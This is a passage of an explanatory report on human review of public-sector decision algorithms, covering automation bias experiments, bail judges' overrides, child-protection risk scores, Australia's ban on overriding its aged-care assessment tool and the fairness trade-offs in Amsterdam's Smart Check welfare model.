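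### Do reviewers defer to machines?

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a reviewer acts on a wrong result despite evidence against it, for example by refusing an honest claim because the tool flagged it. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the tool raised no alarm, for example by closing a report about a neglected child who has a low risk score.

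Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits and hospitals, but Green also cites a study of the London police. Officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct about three times as often as they really were.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, looked for the same bias in administrative decisions. In three Dutch experiments, participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the assessment. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Everyone read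 that the scores were 95% accurate.

| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people in every group relied on the written assessment. Among citizens, the source of the score made no significant difference, but civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm's score than the consultants'. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias in any of the three experiments.

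This is good evidence that people do not obey a score just because it comes from a machine. But the researchers were testing whether people trust an algorithm more than a human adviser, and roughly one citizen in nine still followed the algorithm against the written assessment. The conflicting evidence was also hard to miss because it appeared next to the score in a small table, whereas an official with a long file first has to find it.

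The civil servants also took part at an unusual time, in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government. When asked for an example of a government algorithm, a third of them mentioned the scandal. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the algorithm and the consultants was smaller and could have been due to chance.

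#### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers might instead follow a tool selectively, when its advice matches a prejudice they already hold. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. To test for it, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a typical Dutch surname for some participants and the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for others. They analysed only the answers of participants of Dutch descent.

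Citizens dismissed the low-scoring teacher 12.3% of the time when she had the Moroccan name El Amrani and 8.6% when she had a Dutch name. Civil servants dismissed her less often with the Moroccan name (5.0%) than with the Dutch one (8.3%). The researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that officials may have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a panel with government links.

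The citizens' result is weak evidence about algorithms specifically. It was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in just the expected direction. Most of the gap also came from people who believed that consultants had produced the score. They dismissed the teacher 12.9% of the time when the name was Moroccan and 6.2% when it was Dutch. Among people who believed an algorithm had produced the score, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The difference between the two groups may be due to chance, but the experiment does not support the researchers' expectation that an algorithm would make people act on their prejudices more.

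Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a more worrying pattern in real decisions. A study of Kentucky found that judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

#### Reviewers who distrust a biased tool and still pass on its bias

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether human review stops a discriminatory tool. They recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for a task on hiring and lending, so the results may not fully apply to public officials.

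Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

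Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory AI equally often, and neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to disregard a machine even when its advice is good. Most participants would have earned more by following the AI every time.

But the advice still affected who was successful. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the generic AI they favoured men, and with the fair AI the gender gap disappeared, although a nationality bias remained. Reviewers can therefore often overrule a tool and still pass on its bias. The choice of model, which an agency makes before any case is reviewed, affected how the professionals treated women more than their own checking did.

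### When overrides add errors

An override helps only if the reviewer is right. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and three reviewers each check all 1,000.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides with good judgement | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
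| Overrides at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |

A reviewer's overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. This is harder with a better tool, because there are fewer mistakes to find. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its results. That is a reasonable warning sign, but the careful reviewer and the random one in this example both override 10% of cases, so the override rate is a poor measure of the quality of review.

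Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured that quality among judges in a large city on the US east coast. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and by law may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions, then recommends release or detention. The study covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

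A judge might override the algorithm only because she is more lenient, which does not mean she predicts badly. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Suppose 15 of the people she released missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 13 of the algorithm's 80. Her overrides would have made her decisions less accurate. Because both methods detain 20, she would also have jailed two more people who would not have missed court or been arrested.

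Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers therefore used the records of judges who released nearly everyone with a given level of risk to estimate how defendants whom stricter judges jailed would have behaved.

The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, human discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

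The good and bad judges had similar demographics, politics and experience, though the good ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups also overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for apparently similar defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the bad judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

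The weaker judges also gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, and overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became less likely to release other defendants. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows a drop of up to about 12 percentage points.

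Other research also suggests that reviewers intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. For predictions of this kind, overriding the algorithm badly seems to be at least as big a problem as obeying it blindly.

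### Child protection workers who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of case review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool. Staff on the county's hotline use the tool's 20-point score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the score's inputs, often because a database query wrongly returned a zero. Staff therefore saw some scores that were too high or too low, and researchers could later calculate the correct ones.

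De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to test whether staff noticed the wrong scores. Suppose the software showed a 9 for a family whose correct score was 17. If staff simply deferred to the tool, they would be no more likely to investigate that family than any other family with a 9. The study found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

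In a longer analysis with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that staff overrode the tool appropriately in most of the cases studied. In particular, staff identified children whose risk the tool had underestimated. Staff showed a slight automation bias where closing a case needed a supervisor's approval. Racial and economic disparities were substantially smaller in the staff's decisions than they would have been if the tool had decided alone, but no smaller than before the county introduced it.

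Green acknowledges the study but treats it as an exception. The study is limited because it covers a single county and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. But it examined trained staff making real decisions, so it deserves more weight than an experiment in which members of the public imagine being judges.

The hotline staff may have done better than most of the judges partly because they could check the software's mistakes. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could see that the software was wrong when it counted a family's history as zero. Judges had no way to look up whether a defendant would later be arrested. Officials can check many errors in benefit decisions, such as Ines's duplicated employer or the family gift that South Africa's software would count as income. The bail study is therefore a poor guide to whether officials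 can correct these errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most of the evidence for automation bias comes from tasks whose answers a person could in principle check, while most of the evidence for algorithm aversion comes from predictions. People may therefore trust machines too much where checking would help, and too little on predictions, where they are unlikely to do better themselves.

#### What caseworkers say when they see a score

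In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams reviewed 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. The county randomly chose which teams could use a new tool that gave each child a risk score from 1 to 20. Those teams discussed a case and reached a view before opening the score.

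The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, the team had been about to close a report but acted on it after seeing a high score. Otherwise, teams welcomed scores that matched their judgment, ignored those in the middle of the range and explained away those that did not match. One caseworker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

Some of the workers' reasons for disagreeing with a score were good. The tool did not use the new report, so it could not take account of a recent injury or of a counsellor who was already helping the family. Other reasons were based on guesses about how the tool worked. Workers often expected a high score because a parent had a criminal record, although the tool did not use that information. The researchers also did not see anyone question a score that matched the team's own view.

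These workers were not deferring to the tool, but the study cannot show whether they were right to dismiss its scores. One team closed a report of neglect despite a score of 19, and a worker argued that the boy had soap to wash with and that nothing suggested he was malnourished. The team may have caught an error in the score, or it may have missed a child in danger. The recordings also date from soon after the county introduced the tool, and workers knew that researchers were watching, so they may behave differently once the tool is routine.

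Experience may matter too. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of a child abuse hotline, found that newer workers followed the score more closely than senior staff who had decided cases before the tool arrived. As these senior staff retire, an agency may lose the people most willing to depart from the score.

### What good review depends on

The clearest difference between good and bad review is whether the reviewer has relevant information that the tool lacks. The hotline staff had such information, and the best judges used it. The judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report and without speaking to the defendant, and hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. A reviewer who sees only the tool's inputs and its score can do little more than guess whether the score is right.

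Explanations of how a tool reached its result are not a good substitute. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust a tool more even when it was wrong. In the Commission's experiment, participants saw how much each fact about an applicant had counted, and the discriminatory AI still influenced their choices. Ines's official can learn from an explanation that the tool raised her score because it counted a second employer, but needs the employer's letter to find out that she had only one.

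Reviewers also need time to find and use such information. The Colorado teams spent 12 minutes on an average report and up to 40 on a hard one. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely more on a tool.

Reviewers may catch more errors if they form their own view before they see the tool's score, as the Colorado teams did. Green considers this promising, though Fogliato and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. In Colorado, it kept workers' judgment so independent that they got little use from the score. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions goes further and never shows officials the score for a benefit advance. That works when officials can check the facts of a claim, but it would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to improve officials' predictions.

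#### Who pays for a mistake

Officials who are formally allowed to override a tool may still be afraid to do so. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Her explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision. For instance, a judge who releases someone against the tool's advice bears the blame alone if that person commits a crime.

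More public pressure does not seem to help officials catch errors. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed, so the added caution did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

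Managers can create the same fear. One Colorado team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a case "because of the score". Professionals interviewed after the Commission's experiment put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making sure that reviewers know they may override, and that doing so does not harm their careers where managers measure how many cases they finish. Australia, by contrast, has banned all overrides in aged care.

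Overrides can also depend on what an agency has available. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign families to emergency shelters or to scarcer transitional housing. The researchers inferred the usual rule from past decisions because they had no record of an official one. When places in one kind of accommodation had recently become free, caseworkers departed from the rule more often to send families there.

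The paper's mathematical model shows why saving an override can be sensible. Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two days on which to use it. Using it today would give a family two extra months of stable housing. Tomorrow there is a 50% chance of a case in which it would give six months, so saving it is worth three months on average, and the caseworker should wait. Such rationing may be unavoidable when homes are scarce, but it makes no sense when the override would correct a wrongful refusal of a benefit, because the agency owes that money whatever cases come later. A quota or a burdensome approval process could still push officials to save their overrides for the worst mistakes.

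#### Learning from mistakes

Reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. A judge never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, and an official who refuses an honest claim may hear nothing more if the claimant does not appeal. Participants in the Commission's study complained that without feedback they could not judge their own performance or the AI's.

An agency can provide some of this feedback itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the tool is known to be wrong. An agency could also slip such cases into reviewers' ordinary work, using old files in which an appeal has already exposed the error. If reviewers catch 12 of 50, the agency knows that case review misses about three-quarters of errors like these, and it should not tell the public that this review proves the tool is safe.

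## What happens when officials may not overrule the system?

Since 1 November 2025, Australian officials who assess older people for home care have not been allowed to change the funding level produced by a decision tool called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The tool also ranks how urgently each person needs help, which affects how long they wait. Complaints about it have led to an Ombudsman's investigation, a Senate inquiry and a bill to bring back overrides, but there is still no reliable figure for how often its results are wrong.

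### From answers to a funding level

An assessor visits or phones the older person and asks about their health, mobility and circumstances. Officials told a Senate hearing that a complex case can take three hours and that about 24% of assessments happen by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor enters the answers in the IAT. An algorithm then assigns the person to one of eight levels of Support at Home, the main home-care programme, assigns them to a more basic programme, or finds them ineligible.

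The algorithm has three layers, according to emails and briefing notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first is based on what the person can do unaided, and the second on how well their needs are already being met. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than similar ones, using regression equations, which are formulas that give each factor a weight worked out from data. The legal rules spell out the first two layers but not the equations.

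Suppose an 84-year-old named Joan has arthritis and a failing memory. She can't shower alone, but her daughter helps every morning. The algorithm takes account of all this and puts her at Level 4. The assessor thinks she needs Level 5 because the daughter is about to move to another city. If no question on the form covers the move, the assessor can only describe it in a free-text box, which the algorithm doesn't use. The note can shape Joan's support plan but can't raise her funding.

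An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that they decide to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. That check is useful, but no official decides whether Level 4 is right for Joan, so her funding level is in effect an automated decision.

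Brown reports in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, insists AI does not decide what care people get. The first two layers of the system are indeed fixed rules, but the third is closer to a simple trained model.

### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool in a small 2022 trial in which actors played older people. In 2023, assessors tried the questions on real applicants, and the department used the resulting 22,002 assessments to develop the algorithm. The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed that data but did not examine whether the algorithm would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker. The firm advised running such a system for a while before letting it determine anyone's funding.

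Officials told the Senate that "government" had decided to remove the override, a decision The Medical Republic dates to the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. Yet in early guidance the department still told assessors they would have one, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. In March 2026 Rae blamed a "misunderstanding" for the claim that an override had been removed, HelloCare (2026) reported.

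The released emails are hard to reconcile with that. A message to assessment staff, prepared for 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, said a new manual would "clarify" when they could override the tool. They could still do so to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from Level 3 to Level 4. The department was blunter in its briefing notes, where one question it expected from staff began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm used data from over 22,000 assessments and that the department would monitor it. That answer explained where the algorithm came from but gave staff little reason to believe its results were right.

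The notes cite section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each level and does not allow a different level to be assigned. That explains why assessors had to stop changing levels, but not why the government wanted rules that left them no discretion. The department blacked out the legal advice in the emails.

### Complaints and reviews

People who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department for a review. By early June 2026 it had received 989 requests, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system, according to Liao. It had finalised 606 of them.

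| Outcome of review | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |

The department therefore changed 59% of the decisions that it either upheld or changed. That is a high rate, but people with a wrong result are more likely to ask for a review. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace of more than 200,000 a year, fewer than 1% of people asked for one. The others did not necessarily have the right result, since a frail person may not have the energy to dispute a decision. The figures also don't show why decisions changed. A reviewer may have corrected a wrong answer on the form, which would not help Joan, whose answers were all accurate.

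Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers benefit financially when their clients receive more funding, but the government has also accepted that the tool fails some people. In June 2026, the government announced a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the IAT repeatedly failed to reflect how fast their condition was worsening.

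An applicant's priority can matter as much as the funding. SBS reported that John Wilson, who was almost 92, got Level 7 funding, worth 58,000 Australian dollars a year and more than his family had expected. But the algorithm gave him a low priority, the family was told to expect a ten-month wait, and he died while waiting. An assessor with the power to override the algorithm might have moved him up the queue. But the length of the queue depends on how much care the government funds, and moving him up would have made somebody else wait longer.

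### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office had failed to question the legality of Robodebt in 2017, but the Ombudsman was much more critical this time. He found in his report of 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how answers led to results.

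He also found that the department had failed to follow two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations. The first was that people should be able to have an automated decision reviewed and read a plain explanation of it, and that the government should publish the rules and algorithms it uses. The second was to set up the auditing body, which a single department could hardly do alone.

The Ombudsman wrote that the IAT was a "technological black box" without more transparency. A year earlier, an official had argued in one of the released emails that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair, because an expert could easily read the equations, but only if the department published them. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report. The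 Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. MND Australia, a motor neurone disease charity, had warned in April in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints alone might miss the central problem. The department defended the algorithm by citing the 2023 trial and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to make changes. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. His findings are strong evidence that the department ran the system badly, but they can't show whether most people get the right level of care.

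He recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases.

### Why the government wanted fixed results

The government removed discretion because it thought discretion had been unfair. Greg Pugh, a senior department official, told the Senate hearing that people with similar needs used to get vastly different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved 20% to 25% of packages at the highest of the old programme's four levels, but up to 60% in some parts of the country. The old programme had also built up $4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh took as a sign that some people had been given more than they needed. "The rules have to be the same for everyone,"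 Rae said in *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), a transcript published by his department.

The argument is stronger than critics tend to admit, because the budget is limited. When an assessor raises Joan's level, less money is left for people still waiting, whom the assessor never meets. Applicants with persuasive children might also do better than those with no family. And the government can correct a faulty published rule for everybody at once, but it can't easily correct the habits of thousands of assessors.

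The government has also made concessions. Assessors can now escalate complex cases and change the tool's inputs, though the algorithm still sets the funding. A review route for exceptional circumstances is due to open in January 2027. An independent review of how the IAT sets funding and priority is due to report in the first half of 2027.

But Pugh's figures are only indirect evidence against the old assessors. Some regions may have had more people with high needs, and some people may have left money unspent because they could not find a carer. The algorithm also standardises only the last step. Rae called the assessment the "subjective piece", and two assessors may describe Joan's difficulty in the shower differently, so that she gets a different level from each. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that the IAT contains 11 clinical questionnaires, each with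 its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the tool combines the questionnaires.

### The bill to restore overrides

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore human override, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens sponsored it with the conservative Coalition and Pocock. The bill would let assessors overturn a result if they believed it understated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since November 2025 could ask for a backdated reassessment.

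According to Aged Care Insite, the bill lets assessors raise the algorithm's results but not lower them. This protects applicants, but it would increase costs or lengthen the queue even if assessors were always right, and it would leave any overgenerous results in place.

Just before the vote, the government promised human intervention in "outlier" cases. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, treated this as an admission of failure: "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't." But a tool can work for most people and fail badly for a minority, which is the best reason to allow some overrides.

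The bill also needs the approval of the lower house, where the government was blocking it in October, according to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. In an interim report in November, a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law. The committee found that faulty scoring delays care and forces people into hospitals and care homes too early, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Yesil also makes the sensible point that an override would not repair the algorithm.

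### Rules or discretion?

Governments had to decide whether officials could depart from fixed rules long before they had software. A fixed rule treats people with the same recorded facts alike, lets them predict what they will get, and protects them from an official's whims. It also leaves elected politicians, rather than individual officials, to decide how to share out public money.

Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that nurses, social workers and aged-care assessors use judgement because rules are always incomplete and every client is different. Equal treatment can also require discretion. If two men give the same answers today, but one has a disease that will put him in a wheelchair by Christmas, giving them the same priority is unfair to him.

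The effect of forbidding officials to overrule the system depends largely on whether mistakes by individual assessors or mistakes in the rule are more common. A rule reduces assessors' scattered mistakes, but when the rule itself is wrong, somebody needs the power to depart from it. Seven months after the launch, the government added another rule to deal with motor neurone disease. This works for a recognised diagnosis with a charity to campaign for it, but not for someone like Joan, whose problem is her daughter moving away.

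Experiments on overrides suggest that officials improve on a tool mainly when they know relevant facts that it lacks. Aged-care assessors often have such facts, because they have talked to the person at length and the algorithm ignores their notes. But nobody can look up the "correct" level of care for Joan, so assessors with more freedom might disagree with one another again.

Forbidding overrides may also lead officials to exercise discretion secretly. An assessor who thinks Level 4 is too low for Joan, and has learned which answers raise the score, may be tempted to describe her as frailer than she is. There is no good evidence on how often this happens, but it would be harder to detect than an open override and would distort the data the department uses to refine the algorithm. A compromise would be to let officials override the system in either direction if they give a written reason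 and a second official approves. The IAT already prompts assessors for a reason when they make one of the few overrides still open to them.

### What would show whether overrides help

Open Forum notes that no studies show how well these assessments predict which services people later use or what happens to them. At the Senate hearing, officials could not say how often delegates had challenged a result. The department's *Single Assessment System (SAS) quarterly needs assessment data report* (2026) covers the number of assessments and how long they take, according to its summary.

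The department could start by asking assessors to record their own choice of level before they see the algorithm's. Independent clinicians could then judge a random sample of the disagreements without knowing which level was the assessor's. If they sided with the assessor in 280 of 400 cases and with the algorithm in the other 120, allowing overrides would have cut the number of wrong levels in that sample from 280 to 120. If the numbers were reversed, the ban would be right. The clinicians should also check some cases where the assessor and the algorithm agreed, because both may have missed the same thing.

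To test the government's main worry, two assessors could separately assess the same people. If the levels the two assessors preferred differed from each other far more than the levels the algorithm produced from their answers, unrestricted overrides would bring back much of the old unfairness.

Clinicians' opinions can be wrong, so the government could also allow overrides in some randomly chosen regions before others. It could then compare falls, hospital admissions and moves into care homes between the regions, as well as how long everyone else waits, because generous overrides could lengthen that wait.

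Some of the evidence may already exist. In 2024–25 assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments with the IAT while people still decided the funding. The department could run today's algorithm on those records, find the cases where it would have given much less or much more than a person did, and check what happened to the people assessed. The old programme had four levels instead of eight, so the comparison would be rough, but it would not require a new trial or a change in the law.

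## Can bias testing make a fraud model fair?

Bias testing can reveal that a fraud model treats groups unequally, but it may not make the model fair, because reducing one inequality can increase another. Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city took far more care over it than Rotterdam or the Dutch tax authority had taken over their models, but abandoned it in November 2023 after a live pilot produced new biases.

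### How Amsterdam built the model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures cited in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

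The city's team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as the value of their assets, whether they had claimed benefits before and how many addresses they had on file. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact contributed to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

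The team left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided facts that can act as substitutes for them, such as postcodes. Leaving out sensitive facts is often not enough. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) gives the example of a school admissions model that favours British applicants. When the school removes nationality from the model, it still admits hardly any foreigners, because the model also uses postcodes, which are closely related to nationality. The team therefore planned to check the model's results for each group as well.

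The training data had two weaknesses. Its labels recorded whether each past case had deserved an investigation, and the city admitted that they depended partly on subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases were also labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for the experiment to stop. It argued that processing every applicant's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure leaves out honest mistakes, which the model was also meant to find. Even so, the council was questioning whether the tool was worth using at all, which can't be settled by testing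 for bias. The team responded by removing age and some other facts, and continued the experiment.

### One model, four measures of bias

Before using the model on live cases, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results by nationality. "Blameless" here means an application did not warrant an investigation.

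| Measure (technical name) | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged (statistical parity) | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

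Foreign and Dutch applicants both had grounds to complain about the model. It was much more likely to flag a blameless foreign applicant than a blameless Dutch one, but among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong more often about those who were Dutch.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged across groups. Officials reasoned that the harm came from needless investigations, so each group should face them at the same rate. They decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong because they thought this measure reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

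This was a reasonable choice, but it would not have treated blameless people equally. The published figures imply that about 470 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants in the test data warranted investigation, compared with about 597 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. That leaves about 530 blameless Dutch applicants and 403 blameless non-Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the city would have met its goal, but 28% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of the blameless non-Dutch applicants would have faced an investigation.

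These figures include honest mistakes and come from data in which cases worth investigating were unusually common, so they do not show that 60% of foreign applicants cheat. They also depend on investigators' judgement. If investigators were stricter with foreigners, some of the flags counted as correct in the table were wrong.

### Why a model cannot satisfy every measure

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the problem a model is meant to detect. When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect model can't be equally accurate for both by every measure.

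Suppose the city required equal treatment in two respects. In each group, the model must catch half of the problem applications, and one in three of its flags must be wrong. With base rates of 47% and 60%, the results would be as follows.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Problem applications | 470 | 600 |
| Correct flags (half of these) | 235 | 300 |
| Wrong flags (one for every two correct flags) | 118 | 150 |
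| Blameless applicants | 530 | 400 |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 22% | 38% |

The group with more problem applications gets more correct flags. To keep the ratio of wrong to correct flags the same in both groups, it must also get more wrong flags. These are spread across fewer blameless people, so each is more likely to be flagged. No adjustment to the model can avoid this while the two conditions hold.

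The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the relationship as an equation, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses to explain the conflict. In words, it is:

*share of blameless people flagged = (problem cases ÷ blameless people) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × share of problem cases caught*

If the last two terms are the same for both groups but the first differs, the share of blameless people flagged must differ too. The exceptions are when the groups have the same base rate or when the model is perfect and so flags no blameless people. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) credits the general result to Chouldechova and to a team led by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg.

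The same conflict was at issue in the dispute over COMPAS, the tool that Wisconsin's judges may consider in sentencing. According to Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Yet COMPAS met another standard, *calibration*, which requires a given score to correspond to the same level of risk for every group.

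The gaps between groups can shrink on all the measures together, although the mathematics rules out exact equality on all of them. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell and Bynum, 2023) shows that many models can come close to equality on three measures at once, even when base rates differ moderately. A more accurate model also makes fewer mistakes to distribute between groups. Lighthouse therefore goes too far when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

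An agency still has to decide which gap matters most, and that depends on what happens to the people it flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that missed cases may matter most for a test that only triggers a second look, while a court deciding whom to jail should worry about jailing blameless people. Smart Check's flags led only to a second look, but that could involve a home visit and a delayed payment.

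### How reweighting moved the bias

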